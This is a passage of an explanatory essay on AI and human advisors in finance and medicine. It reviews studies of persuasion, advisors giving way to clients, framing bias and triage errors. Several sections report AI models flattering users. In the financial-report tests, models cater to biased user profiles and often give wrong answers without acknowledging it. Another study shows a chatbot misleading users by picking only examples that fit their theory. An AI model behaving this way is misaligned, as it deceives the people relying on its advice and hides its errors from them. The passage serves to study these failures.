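The assistant didn't just tell investors what they wanted to hear. They asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but it recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. That is a high rate for financial advice, which people usually ignore, although some investors may have been about to buy anyway.

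Two changes to the platform's instructions for the AI assistant suggest that the assistant influences what people buy. In December 2025, the platform began encouraging the assistant to recommend specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers that recommended buying a particular investment rose from 18% to 33%, then dropped to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. If people were only turning to the assistant as they became interested in sensible investing, their interests would have had to change twice on the same schedule, which is unlikely.

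The same episode shows how much influence the platform had, since it changed what its customers bought by rewriting an instruction that they presumably never saw. Here the assistant mostly recommended cheap funds, but Greubel and colleagues' experiment showed that the same kind of influence can sell bad ones.

Gupta reports that investors were much more likely to act on advice that drew on their portfolios, such as by citing stocks they owned. Other information about the investor, including her preferences, had no detectable effect. This is only a correlation, and people who ask detailed questions about their holdings may already be readier to trade. But it fits Longoni and colleagues' finding that people want advice suited to their own case, and it suggests that financial details are the ones that persuade. "You hold one broad fund, so no single company's collapse can hurt you much" might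 persuade a worried investor better than a sentence about how anxious she must be.

She would gain little from the improvement Baldinger measured, though, because she already owns a diversified fund. The danger is that she will sell it in a panic, and a study of what people buy provides little evidence about that. Baldinger also studied customers of a single platform, who had chosen to sign up and connect their accounts.

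Good advice on individual purchases could still leave someone with poor finances over a lifetime. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They simulated each person's finances over a lifetime of following the answers. Most people would move closer to what life-cycle theory recommends, which is roughly to save and borrow so that their standard of living stays fairly steady from youth to old age. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice for decades, but in the example of Plans A and B, whether the investor stuck to her plan made most of the difference between a good outcome and a bad one.

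### Changing what people do without changing what they believe

In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied inflation, a much more common worry than a stock market crash. In July 2026, they randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group read about actual past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and the fourth did neither.

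Most people asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But they left people about as uncertain as before, and made little difference to their understanding of economic concepts or their explanations of what drives inflation. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what is coming but not how to respond, and that advice helps them decide how to respond.

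A change in spending may not be an improvement. In standard economic models, someone who expects prices to rise faster has a reason to buy a car or washing machine before it costs more. Cutting back may suit a family whose wages aren't keeping up with prices, but it is questionable as general advice.

The result gives some support to staying silent. If people act on advice while their beliefs stay the same, "keep the fund" may be all the investor needs, and explaining the headlines would be wasted effort. But these conversations barely tested explanation, because people mostly asked what to do about their budgets and the assistant had little occasion to correct their account of inflation. An advisor that set out to explain why a particular story was mistaken might have more success changing beliefs.

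It matters because the investor has to keep her fund for 20 years, and other headlines will scare her. Suppose she has one serious scare a year. If a reply helps her through each one but leaves her believing that headlines predict crashes, she might still have a 3% chance of selling each time, which would give her a 46% chance of selling at least once in 20 years. If an explanation weakened that belief and cut the yearly chance to 1%, the 20-year chance would be 18%. In the earlier example, keeping all her savings in the fund was the better plan only if her chance of abandoning it was below 22%.

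## Does answering the concern lead advisors to give way?

An explanation can help the investor keep her fund only if the advisor still recommends the fund at the end of the conversation. An advisor that takes her headline seriously might end up agreeing with her, and in Gennaioli and colleagues' model, trusted managers can profit from doing so. If this were unavoidable, silence would look like a much better policy. Researchers have looked for this tendency to give way in bank branches, insurance sales, doctors' practices and AI models.

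### What one bank's minutes recorded

From January 2010, German law required financial advisors to write minutes of their meetings with clients, listing the products discussed and the reasons for each recommendation. In *Client Involvement in Expert Advice*, Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues (2018) used the minutes of 16,933 meetings at a large bank to find clients who had arrived with a particular investment in mind. They searched for phrases such as "client insists" and "own research", then checked the matches by hand. One client wanted to put 18,000 euros into a Jamaican bond. Another wanted an asset because his son owned it. Of the 6,204 clients, 472 (8%) came to at least one meeting with a particular investment in mind.

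The bank expected its advisors to recommend mutual funds from a standard list, but let them discuss anything a client raised. About 59% of the products they recommended came from the list. Advisors were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend a listed product to clients who brought their own ideas than to other clients. The gap was still 7 points after Hackethal and colleagues accounted for clients' wealth, risk tolerance and existing investments, and for which advisor they saw. A recommendation that began as the client's idea was about 9 points more likely to be for a single company's shares, even if the client owned no shares, and the effect was larger for clients who already held a lot of shares.

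Clients with ideas ended up less diversified. They held 2.6 percentage points more of their portfolios in single stocks, against an average of about 8%, and more of their shares were in German companies. Their returns were not significantly different from other clients', but they took more risk to earn them. The Sharpe ratio measures this trade-off by dividing the return above a safe interest rate by the portfolio's volatility. The average client's ratio was 0.45, and having ideas lowered it by about 0.06. At the average client's volatility of 6% a year, that is equivalent to losing about 0.36 percentage points of return a year.

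The advisors may not have caused all of this loss. Clients with ideas were wealthier, more often male and more willing to take risks. They also made a third of their purchases without advice, compared to a fifth for the other clients. The minutes also leave out most of what was said. An advisor who argued against the Jamaican bond for half an hour before giving in could have written much the same record as one who agreed at once.

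The bank's standard advice was also expensive. Its own managed funds charged an average of 2.28% a year, and the list contained no index funds. If a broad index fund had cost 0.3%, a client who insisted on one instead of the bank's own fund would have saved about 2 percentage points a year, over five times the loss from the lower Sharpe ratio. Giving way to that client would have improved the advice. But clients with ideas rarely pushed for cheaper funds. Excluding the bank's own funds, the funds they ended up with were slightly more expensive than other clients'.

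Hackethal and colleagues also had satisfaction scores for 1,618 of the clients, based on how likely each client was to recommend the bank to friends. Clients with ideas were as satisfied as the rest, so a bank that judged its advice by satisfaction would not have noticed the extra risk. The similar scores fit the theory that advisors gave each type of client what they liked, though nobody knows how clients with ideas would have reacted to a refusal.

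At most 10% of these advisors' monthly pay depended on factors such as new business and client satisfaction, and the rest was fixed. So removing sales commissions doesn't remove the temptation to give way. Hackethal and colleagues suggest that advisors on a flat fee may even be more likely to accept a client's harmful request. This is a reason to worry about AI advisors sold by subscription.

### Advisors who disagree when it pays

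*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports an audit study in which people were trained to pose as clients of US financial advisers, so the researchers could control what each client said and owned. Some clients had been chasing recent high returns, some held a lot of stock in one company, and others held low-fee index funds. The advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money, such as chasing returns. But when a client had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio, the advisers pushed for actively managed funds with higher fees.

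The advisors were therefore capable of contradicting a client. They agreed with bad ideas and disagreed with good ones when doing so benefited them. This suggests that an advisor's incentives matter more than whether it discusses the client's ideas.

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, separated clients' beliefs from their needs. Their auditors visited life insurance agents in India and asked about two kinds of policy. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings and earns the agent a much larger commission. Term insurance is far better for most customers, and together with a savings account it can provide over six times as much value as a whole life policy.

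Each auditor described one of two needs, chosen at random. Some wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which calls for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save, which might justify a whole life policy. Each auditor also mentioned having heard that one of the two products, chosen separately at random, might be good.

In the 2013 version of the paper, agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when they heard that the customer needed cheap cover. Hearing that the customer had been told term insurance was good had almost as large an effect, at 10 points. This second effect is a recommendation shift, which is the change in a recommendation when only the client's stated concern is added.

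When agents accommodated the customer's belief, they mostly did so by adding a term policy to a whole life policy. When the customer needed term insurance, only 5% of agents recommended term alone, while 74% recommended whole life alone. An advisor can please a client with a small concession and still sell the expensive product.

Agents were more likely to recommend a suitable product when the auditor said the suggestion came from another agent who might get the sale than when the auditor said it came from a friend. An AI user can get a second opinion in a minute, which might have a similar effect if chatbot companies cared about losing her.

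Anagol and colleagues point out that an agent may treat a customer's belief as evidence of what the customer needs. A customer who has heard good things about term insurance may well want cover without a savings component. An advisor can check this by asking. The data can't show which agents made a reasonable inference and which simply wanted a sale.

### Patients who ask for a drug

Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them for viral illnesses, partly, they say, because patients ask for them. Hackethal and colleagues, who compare the bank advisors they studied to these doctors, cite a 2015 study by Dekker, Verheij and van der Velden that found the most overprescribing where patients explicitly expected antibiotics. Patients who expect a drug may also be sicker than those who don't, so this kind of evidence can't show how much the expectation itself matters.

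A randomised trial, *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), avoids that problem. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 American doctors, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. Some actors described symptoms of major depression, for which antidepressants are an accepted treatment. Others described an adjustment disorder (distress after a stressful event), for which the case for antidepressants is doubtful. On each visit, the actor asked for a particular brand, asked about medication in general or made no request.

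| Condition the actor described | Prescribed with no request | Prescribed after a general request | Prescribed after a request for a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

Asking for a drug by brand name raised prescribing for adjustment disorder by 45 percentage points. But requests also helped patients who needed treatment. Among patients with major depression, 98% of those who made a general request for medication were offered at least minimally acceptable care (an antidepressant, a referral or a follow-up visit within two weeks), compared with 56% of those who didn't mention drugs. Doctors who ignored all requests would have prescribed fewer unnecessary drugs but left more people with untreated depression.

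The form of the request seems to matter too. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) reports that patients who raised the subject of medication in general got a more thorough evaluation than those who named a brand or asked for nothing. A doctor can answer a request for a brand with a yes or no, but has a reason to find out more when the question is general. The patient in our example has asked for a specific scan, and his advisor can widen the question by asking about the tiredness that prompted it.

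Requests affected the doctors' diagnoses as well as their prescriptions. *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that doctors were more likely to consider and record a mental health diagnosis after a request. For adjustment disorder, the rate rose from 18% to 50%, though the actors described the same symptoms whether or not they made a request. Perhaps the request made doctors look more carefully, or perhaps some wanted a diagnosis to justify the prescription. In the second case, those doctors would be catering to the patient in their stated reasons as well as in the treatment.

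The trial also gives some evidence on whether engaging makes a doctor easier to sway. The researchers later scored recordings of the visits for how fully each doctor had explored and validated the patient's concerns. In the third of visits with the lowest scores, prescribing depended almost entirely on whether the patient had asked, and the patient's condition made little difference. In the other two thirds, the condition and the request mattered about equally, each raising the odds of a prescription roughly fourfold or more.

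So the doctors who engaged least were the most influenced by requests. If a doctor doesn't explore why a patient wants a drug, the request may be the most prominent thing to act on. A doctor who asks about sleep, appetite and recent events has other grounds for a decision. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to explore concerns, and exploration had a drawback. Among patients with adjustment disorder who hadn't asked for a drug, about one in ten got one in visits with higher scores, compared with none in those with the lowest.

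### Refusing from the patient's point of view

Doctors in the trial refused an antidepressant in 88 of the 199 visits in which the actor asked for one, according to an analysis led by Paterniti and reported in HealthDay's *Doctors Have Many Ways to Say 'No'*. They gave a plain "no" in only five of those 88 visits. In 53, they based the refusal on the patient's perspective.

The actors also reported "significantly higher visit satisfaction" when the doctor refused in this way, according to the researchers quoted in Medical Xpress' *Strategies help clinicians say 'no' to inappropriate treatment requests* (2010). Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether refusing a request lowers satisfaction, according to I.M. Matters' *Successful strategies found for refusing antidepressant requests* (2010). The effect on satisfaction may depend on how the doctor refuses.

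The actors weren't ill and didn't want what they asked for, which made a refusal easier to accept. The doctors also chose their own approach, so those who started from the patient's perspective may have been more likeable in other ways. And some refusals were probably mistakes, since half the roles in the trial were patients with major depression. Still, these visits show that doctors can take a request seriously, explain their decision and keep to it without annoying the patient. This weakens the excuse that an advisor has to give way to keep the client.

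An AI advisor could handle the scan in the same way, by asking the patient what he hopes to learn from it. If he wants to know why he is tired, a blood test for low iron is more likely to answer that than a scan for a disease he almost certainly doesn't have. The advisor would help with what worries him without changing its advice about the scan.

### What AI models do with the user's views

AI models don't earn commissions, but they may give way for other reasons, including how companies train them. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models on questions about companies' financial reports. The questions had known answers, such as a company's revenue growth over three years, so a wrong answer was easy to identify. The researchers put pressure on the models in three ways:

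- In a rebuttal, the user said the model's answer was wrong and asked it to try again.
- In a contradiction, the user also proposed a different answer, which was incorrect.
- In a biased profile, the model received invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences or past behaviour, which the researchers had designed to pull it away from the right answer.

The table shows the share of correct answers on FinanceBench, a set of questions that come with the relevant documents.

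| Model | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | Biased profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 83% | 84% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 72% | 45% | 45% or 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 73% | 70% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

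Average accuracy across seven models fell from 83% to 78% after a rebuttal and 75% after a contradiction, but to 37% with a biased profile. These averages exclude Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the paper gives two different figures for it with a biased profile. When the profile was neutral, such as a note that the user likes brief answers, every model was right at least 80% of the time.

On a second test, Finance Agent, the models had to find the information themselves using software tools. Even without pressure, they were right less often than on the first test, and the effect of a biased profile varied more. The profile lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy from 50% to 12% and GPT-5.2's from 67% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 65%. But when Opus looked up the profile in a memory tool instead of reading it in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 54%.

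The models' wrong answers often did not acknowledge the profile's influence. On FinanceBench, with the profile in the prompt, the share of wrong answers without an acknowledgement ranged from 52% to 85%, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues consider a wrong answer much less harmful if it acknowledges the influence, because people can then notice the problem.

An open argument did less harm than background information. A rebuttal comes after the model has worked out an answer it can defend, whereas a profile comes before and can affect which figures the model looks for and which formula it uses. The investor mentions her headline in her first message, so her case may be closer to the profile than to the rebuttal.

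Some of the errors look like reasonable responses to the user, though. In one sample profile, the user's team uses a simpler formula than the official answer does to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. A human assistant would probably use the team's formula and mention the difference. Another sample describes a senior analyst who has reported AI assistants for giving growth figures above 18% and can veto the use of AI tools at the firm. Few worried investors put that much pressure on an advisor. The researchers wrote the profiles to mislead, and newer models have replaced the models they tested, so the figures don't measure how often an advisor today would give way to an ordinary worry.

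Zhao and colleagues tried three remedies on FinanceBench. The most successful used a second AI model to remove biasing information before the main model saw it, which raised the same seven models' average accuracy from 37% to 64%. Labelling the profile as very unreliable and the financial documents as very reliable raised the average to 51%. The labels raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 55% to 83% but didn't help GPT-5 Nano at all. Finally, the researchers trained a small open model on 1,000 finance questions, half with misleading profiles added. Its accuracy with a biased profile rose only from 36% to 38%.

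A filter that removed too much would cause trouble for the advisor. It couldn't answer the investor's question without the headline, and it would give her the wrong advice if it didn't know she needs the money in the spring. The advisor could instead work out its recommendation from a version of her message with only her opinions about the market removed, then see the whole message when it writes the reply. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and it works only if the filter can tell her opinions from facts about her circumstances.

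### Misleading with true facts

An advisor can keep its recommendation, say nothing false and still cater to the user by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose the patient's advisor tells him that the rare disease begins with tiredness, that it can strike people in their thirties and that doctors often miss it at first. All of this could be true. But if the advisor leaves out that only 1 person in 100,000 has the disease, the patient may well book the scan, even if the reply ends by advising against it.

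Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this kind of selection can mislead even a perfectly logical user. Their imaginary user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here *h* is a theory, d₀ is what the user knew at the start, and d₁ is an example the advisor gives her. An unbiased advisor draws its examples from what really happens, while a sycophantic one draws them from what would happen if her theory were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats each example as independent evidence.

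Suppose the investor thinks there is a 25% chance that alarming headlines predict bad years. If they do, three quarters of such headlines come before a bad year. If they don't, one quarter do, because a quarter of all years are bad. She asks the advisor what happened after similar headlines in the past. Each headline that came before a bad year triples the odds that such headlines are predictive, and each one that came before a good year divides them by three.

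| Examples the advisor gives | Number followed by a bad year | Chance she gives her theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| Four typical ones | 1 | 3.6% |
| Four that fit her theory | 3 | 75% |
| Eight that fit her theory | 6 | 96% |

Every example in the table could be real, since history contains plenty of headlines of both kinds. The advisor only has to mention false alarms as rarely as her theory would predict, not hide them all.

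Batista and Griffiths also prove that users as a group learn nothing from such an advisor. They assume that the chance of someone stating a theory equals their degree of belief in it, so a quarter of investors like ours would tell the advisor that headlines predict bad years and the rest would say they don't. After one example chosen to fit what each investor said, 37.5% of all the investors have heard of a headline that came before a bad year. Their belief rises to 50% and the others' falls to 10%, so the average is still 25%. But someone who keeps repeating the same theory and getting examples to match will become more and more certain of it, whether or not it is true.

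To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths had 557 participants work out a rule with an AI chatbot. Everyone began with the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which fit the rule. They guessed the rule three times, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time and seeing another set of numbers between guesses. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. The set 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm that guess, while 2, 8, 14 would show that it was too narrow. The researchers varied how the chatbot, which was based on GPT-5.1, chose the sets.

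| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sets that fit the rule but not the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sets that fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which sets to give | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version praised participants but had no instructions about the numbers, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses, and both left people more confident. People who saw random examples were about five times as likely to find the rule as those with the ordinary chatbot. They also lost much of their confidence, which was useful because most first guesses were wrong.

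Deliberately contradicting people worked only about half as well as giving them random examples. An example chosen to contradict the user's theory still depends on that theory, and may reveal little about what else could be true. The investor's advisor would make a similar mistake if it answered her headline with a list of famous false alarms. Telling her how many such headlines came before bad years and how many came before good ones would be more informative.

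The number game had low stakes, and more people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group (16%) than in the confirming group (2%). The difference in discovery between the groups given confirming and disconfirming examples could be due to chance. The results also seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. But their chatbot gave arguments on both sides and often supplied relevant facts, while Batista and Griffiths' participants depended on a chatbot for examples. The danger is probably greatest when a user presents a theory and asks for evidence about it, which is roughly what the investor does when she asks whether her headline means a crash is coming.

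### Telling engaging from catering in practice

A client's concern can justify asking questions even when it doesn't justify changing the advice. The German client who wanted an asset because his son owned it might have been planning to manage the family's money jointly, or he might just have assumed his son knew best. An advisor who asked could adapt the recommendation to a plan for joint management. If the client was only relying on his son's judgment, the advisor could explain why the asset was a poor choice and, if the client still wanted it, record the purchase in the minutes as his instruction, not as advice.

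When an advisor changes a recommendation after a client raises a concern, it should be able to name a fact about the client that justifies the change, such as her having sold everything in the last crash. An AI advisor can check itself by working out its recommendation with and without the headline that worries her. If the two recommendations differ and it can't find a fact about her that justifies the difference, it is probably catering to her concern.

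An advisor could pass this check by keeping its recommendation, yet still pick its facts to suit the user. To catch that, the advisor can ask what it would tell someone with the opposite view. If another investor had read that the market was about to soar and wanted to borrow money to buy more shares, the advisor should be just as ready to tell him how little such headlines predict.

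## Can an AI tell noise from information?

An advisor that ignores the investor's headline, explains it or makes a concession to it has first decided that the headline is noise. Researchers have found AI models getting this decision wrong both by letting irrelevant details change their advice and by dismissing information that should have changed it.

### Stocks in the news

Barber and Odean found that individual investors tend to buy stocks that are in the news, and AI models seem to do the same. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan's *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several models and found that the models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research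 Finds* (2026). A version of ChatGPT held only about 20 assets and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash also picked concentrated portfolios. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) points out that heavily covered stocks dominate financial data, so the models may have learned to favor them from their training data.

Large companies get more coverage, so even a sensible index fund consists mostly of famous companies. Putting a fifth of someone's savings into one company is harder to defend. The portfolios beat the S&P 500, but not by a statistically significant margin once Carlin and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of stock in them.

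The result also depends on what the user asks. Choukhmane and colleagues found that when ordinary people described their finances to GPT-5.2 and asked for advice, it recommended putting only a few percent of their money into individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency. So an AI that sensibly recommends a fund to someone asking about her savings may still base its picks on headlines when she asks which shares to buy.

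### The same facts in different words

A change of wording that leaves the facts unchanged is noise by definition. According to LeCompte, in *AIs Only Human?*, Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans tested 48 models for 11 biases, using 25 pairs of prompts for each. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes two of the tests, which the researchers ran at Auburn University and the University of Tulsa. In one, the prompt gave a bond either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10% chance of losing it. Models were much more likely to recommend the bond in the first version. In the other, the researchers gave a model everything it needed to value a share, then added that the price had been $50 a year earlier, and the old price influenced the valuation. Newer models were less susceptible to both effects but more averse to losses.

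Models that are less susceptible to framing can still be affected by it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, with the odds in each stated as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. Across the models, the recommendation changed in 32% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5, and 23% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when given the chance of success but said no when given the chance of failure.

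An investor who has just read an alarming headline will probably ask about the 25% chance of a bad year, not the 75% chance of a good one. An advisor could protect her by restating the odds in a standard form before it decides. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34% to 7%.

Irrelevant numbers may be harder for models to ignore. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that such numbers pulled estimates towards them in all seven models tested, and that letting the models reason for longer didn't fix this. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from Huang and colleagues, who found the effect weaker in larger models and in reasoning models, and from Lou and Sun, who found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number.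 Results on framing also conflict. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 models in which the framing of risky choices affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

### A good estimate and a bad choice

An advisor can judge the odds correctly and still give the wrong advice. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 three times in four, and a bad one paid it one time in four. The models didn't know which kind they had, but they could work out the odds from past results. After *n* rounds in which the stock paid $10 *k* times, the chance that it is good is:

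1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

Two wins in two rounds make it 90%. The stock is the better bet only above 80%, where its expected payoff passes $3.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture and asked them to describe the memories it brought to mind. Zheng told them that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones. Their estimates of whether the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct figures.

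Zheng estimates that the pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models' choices about an eighth as much as they affected the older models' choices. But across all the models, the effect was nearly three times as large when a model reported low confidence in its estimate. When Zheng asked for the estimate right after the picture, the picture distorted the estimate too.

An advisor could therefore correctly tell the investor that her headline predicts almost nothing, and still recommend bonds because of the headline. It can catch this mistake by comparing its recommendation with its own numbers. If selling makes sense only above a 40% chance of a bad year, and the advisor estimates 27%, it should recommend keeping the fund.

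Bini, Cong and colleagues found a similar split. As models became more advanced, their answers about beliefs became more rational, while their answers about preferences became more human-like. This result and the stronger loss aversion in the Auburn tests suggest that a newer model might assess the headline well but recommend more caution than the investor wants. An advisor should ask her how much risk she can accept instead of applying its own preference.

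### Typos and drama in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged, then asked four models, including GPT-4, what care each patient needed. Dramatic language made the models 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer about whether the patient should manage at home. The increase was 10 points for anxious, uncertain language and 7 for typos. Zewe, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports that the models recommended staying at home more often when messages were altered, and that they made about 7% more errors for female patients.

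A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared models with practising physicians. GPT-4o was right about 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language was rewritten to be dramatic. Some rewrites may have changed how serious a case sounded, so the researchers also analysed separately the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across changes of tone and gender and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

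The errors didn't always go in the same direction. In the first study, altered messages led the models to recommend less care. In the follow-up, the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered messages often made this worse. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by making a model more or less cautious. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the size of the effect could be quite different today.

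Formal language can mislead a model too. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a test in which models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time in casual language, but 46% of the time when the same claims were written like a hospital note. Our patient's article could sway an advisor just by sounding medical.

### How different people ask for advice

Wording isn't always noise, because people with different needs write differently. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated lifetimes of following GPT-5.2's advice, using requests written by different groups. They gave the simulated people in each comparison the same luck with jobs and markets, so the gaps in their outcomes came from what people wrote and how the model responded.

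| Whose requests | Difference in wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | −$45,878 (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |
| People who had never used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | −$99,797 (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women, compared with men | −$59,890 (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers took the 83% of requests that didn't mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. With the same label, requests written by women led to 0.92 percentage points less in stocks than requests written by men. Labeling a request "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the share in stocks by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote it.

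Some of the 0.92 points may reflect real needs. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that women used words such as "loan", "credit" and "grocery" more often, while men were more likely to mention "portfolio" and "crypto". Someone with an expensive loan may do better to repay it than to buy shares, and someone with large household bills may need more cash. But a person's use of the word "portfolio" mostly shows that she has read about investing, and is little evidence of how much risk she can afford.

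The label is harder to interpret because Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether the model was drawing a reasonable inference about women's attitudes to risk or repeating a stereotype. Even if the inference holds on average, an advisor can ask this woman what she would do if her savings fell by a third, and it would learn far more from her answer than from her gender.

Blumberg reports that people with low financial literacy also gave the model less information, so its advice to them was less personal. The people who most need a follow-up question may be the least likely to volunteer the answer, so an advisor shouldn't assume that a user has no debts just because she didn't mention any.

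### Dismissing what matters

A model that learned to disregard everything emotional, informal or unexpected would make the opposite mistake more often. UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's health tool 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies overall. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within a day or two.

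The tool also gave too much weight to reassurance from family and friends. When they played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). That would raise a 10% chance of such advice to about 57%. In one asthma case, the tool listed early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, the lead author said in a press release quoted by DHInsights. As in Zheng's experiment, the tool's assessment was better than its advice. The study came out in February 2026, a month after the tool's launch, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, so the current version may do better.

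An advisor can also dismiss information as noise because the user knows more than it does. Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, describes asking an AI about a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was playing on the television in front of him. The AI insisted he had probably misremembered it. Caulfield also complains that a coding assistant keeps replacing the names of new AI models with older ones because it assumes the new ones don't exist.

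The same thing can happen in financial advice. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found that models' stock recommendations suffered from outdated or invented information. If the investor says her fund announced a merger yesterday, an advisor without access to recent news has no grounds for calling it a rumour.

### One question about an employer

News can also be noise for almost everyone and important to one person. Suppose a man asks whether to put his next $10,000 of savings into a stock-market fund, and mentions a rumour that a retailer is running out of cash. The retailer makes up a thousandth of the fund, so its collapse would cost him about $10. The advisor could reasonably call the rumour noise, but first it asks whether he has any connection with the company, and he says he works there.

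Suppose his chance of losing his job this year was 5% before the rumour, and that such rumours are four times as common at companies about to cut jobs as at others. His chance is now about 17%. If he loses his job with no cash in reserve, borrowing will cost him $6,000. Keeping the $10,000 in cash would avoid that cost but give up $500 of expected return.

| | Chance of losing his job | Expected cost of investing the money | Cost of keeping it in cash | Better choice |
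|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rumour | 5% | $300 | $500 | Invest |
| After the rumour | 17.4% | $1,043 | $500 | Keep cash |

The rumour has changed the right decision, and he is better off by $543. This is true even if the retailer's share price already reflects the news, because his emergency savings don't. If he also owns the company's shares, he has a good reason to sell some of them even if the rumour doesn't help him predict their price, because one bankruptcy could take both his job and his savings.

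The advisor can also work out whether the question was worth asking. If one in ten people who mention such a rumour work for the company, asking gains an average of $54 per person. If only one in a thousand do, it gains 54 cents, which might not be worth the user's time. An advisor should ask only about worries where a plausible answer would change the advice.

The patient's family history is worth asking about for the same reason. If a single dominant gene causes the rare disease, a first cousin's diagnosis gives him roughly a 1 in 8 chance of carrying it. Even if only one carrier in ten falls ill by his age, his risk is about 1 in 80, far above the 1 in 1,000 at which the scan becomes worth having.

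### When the user's belief is evidence

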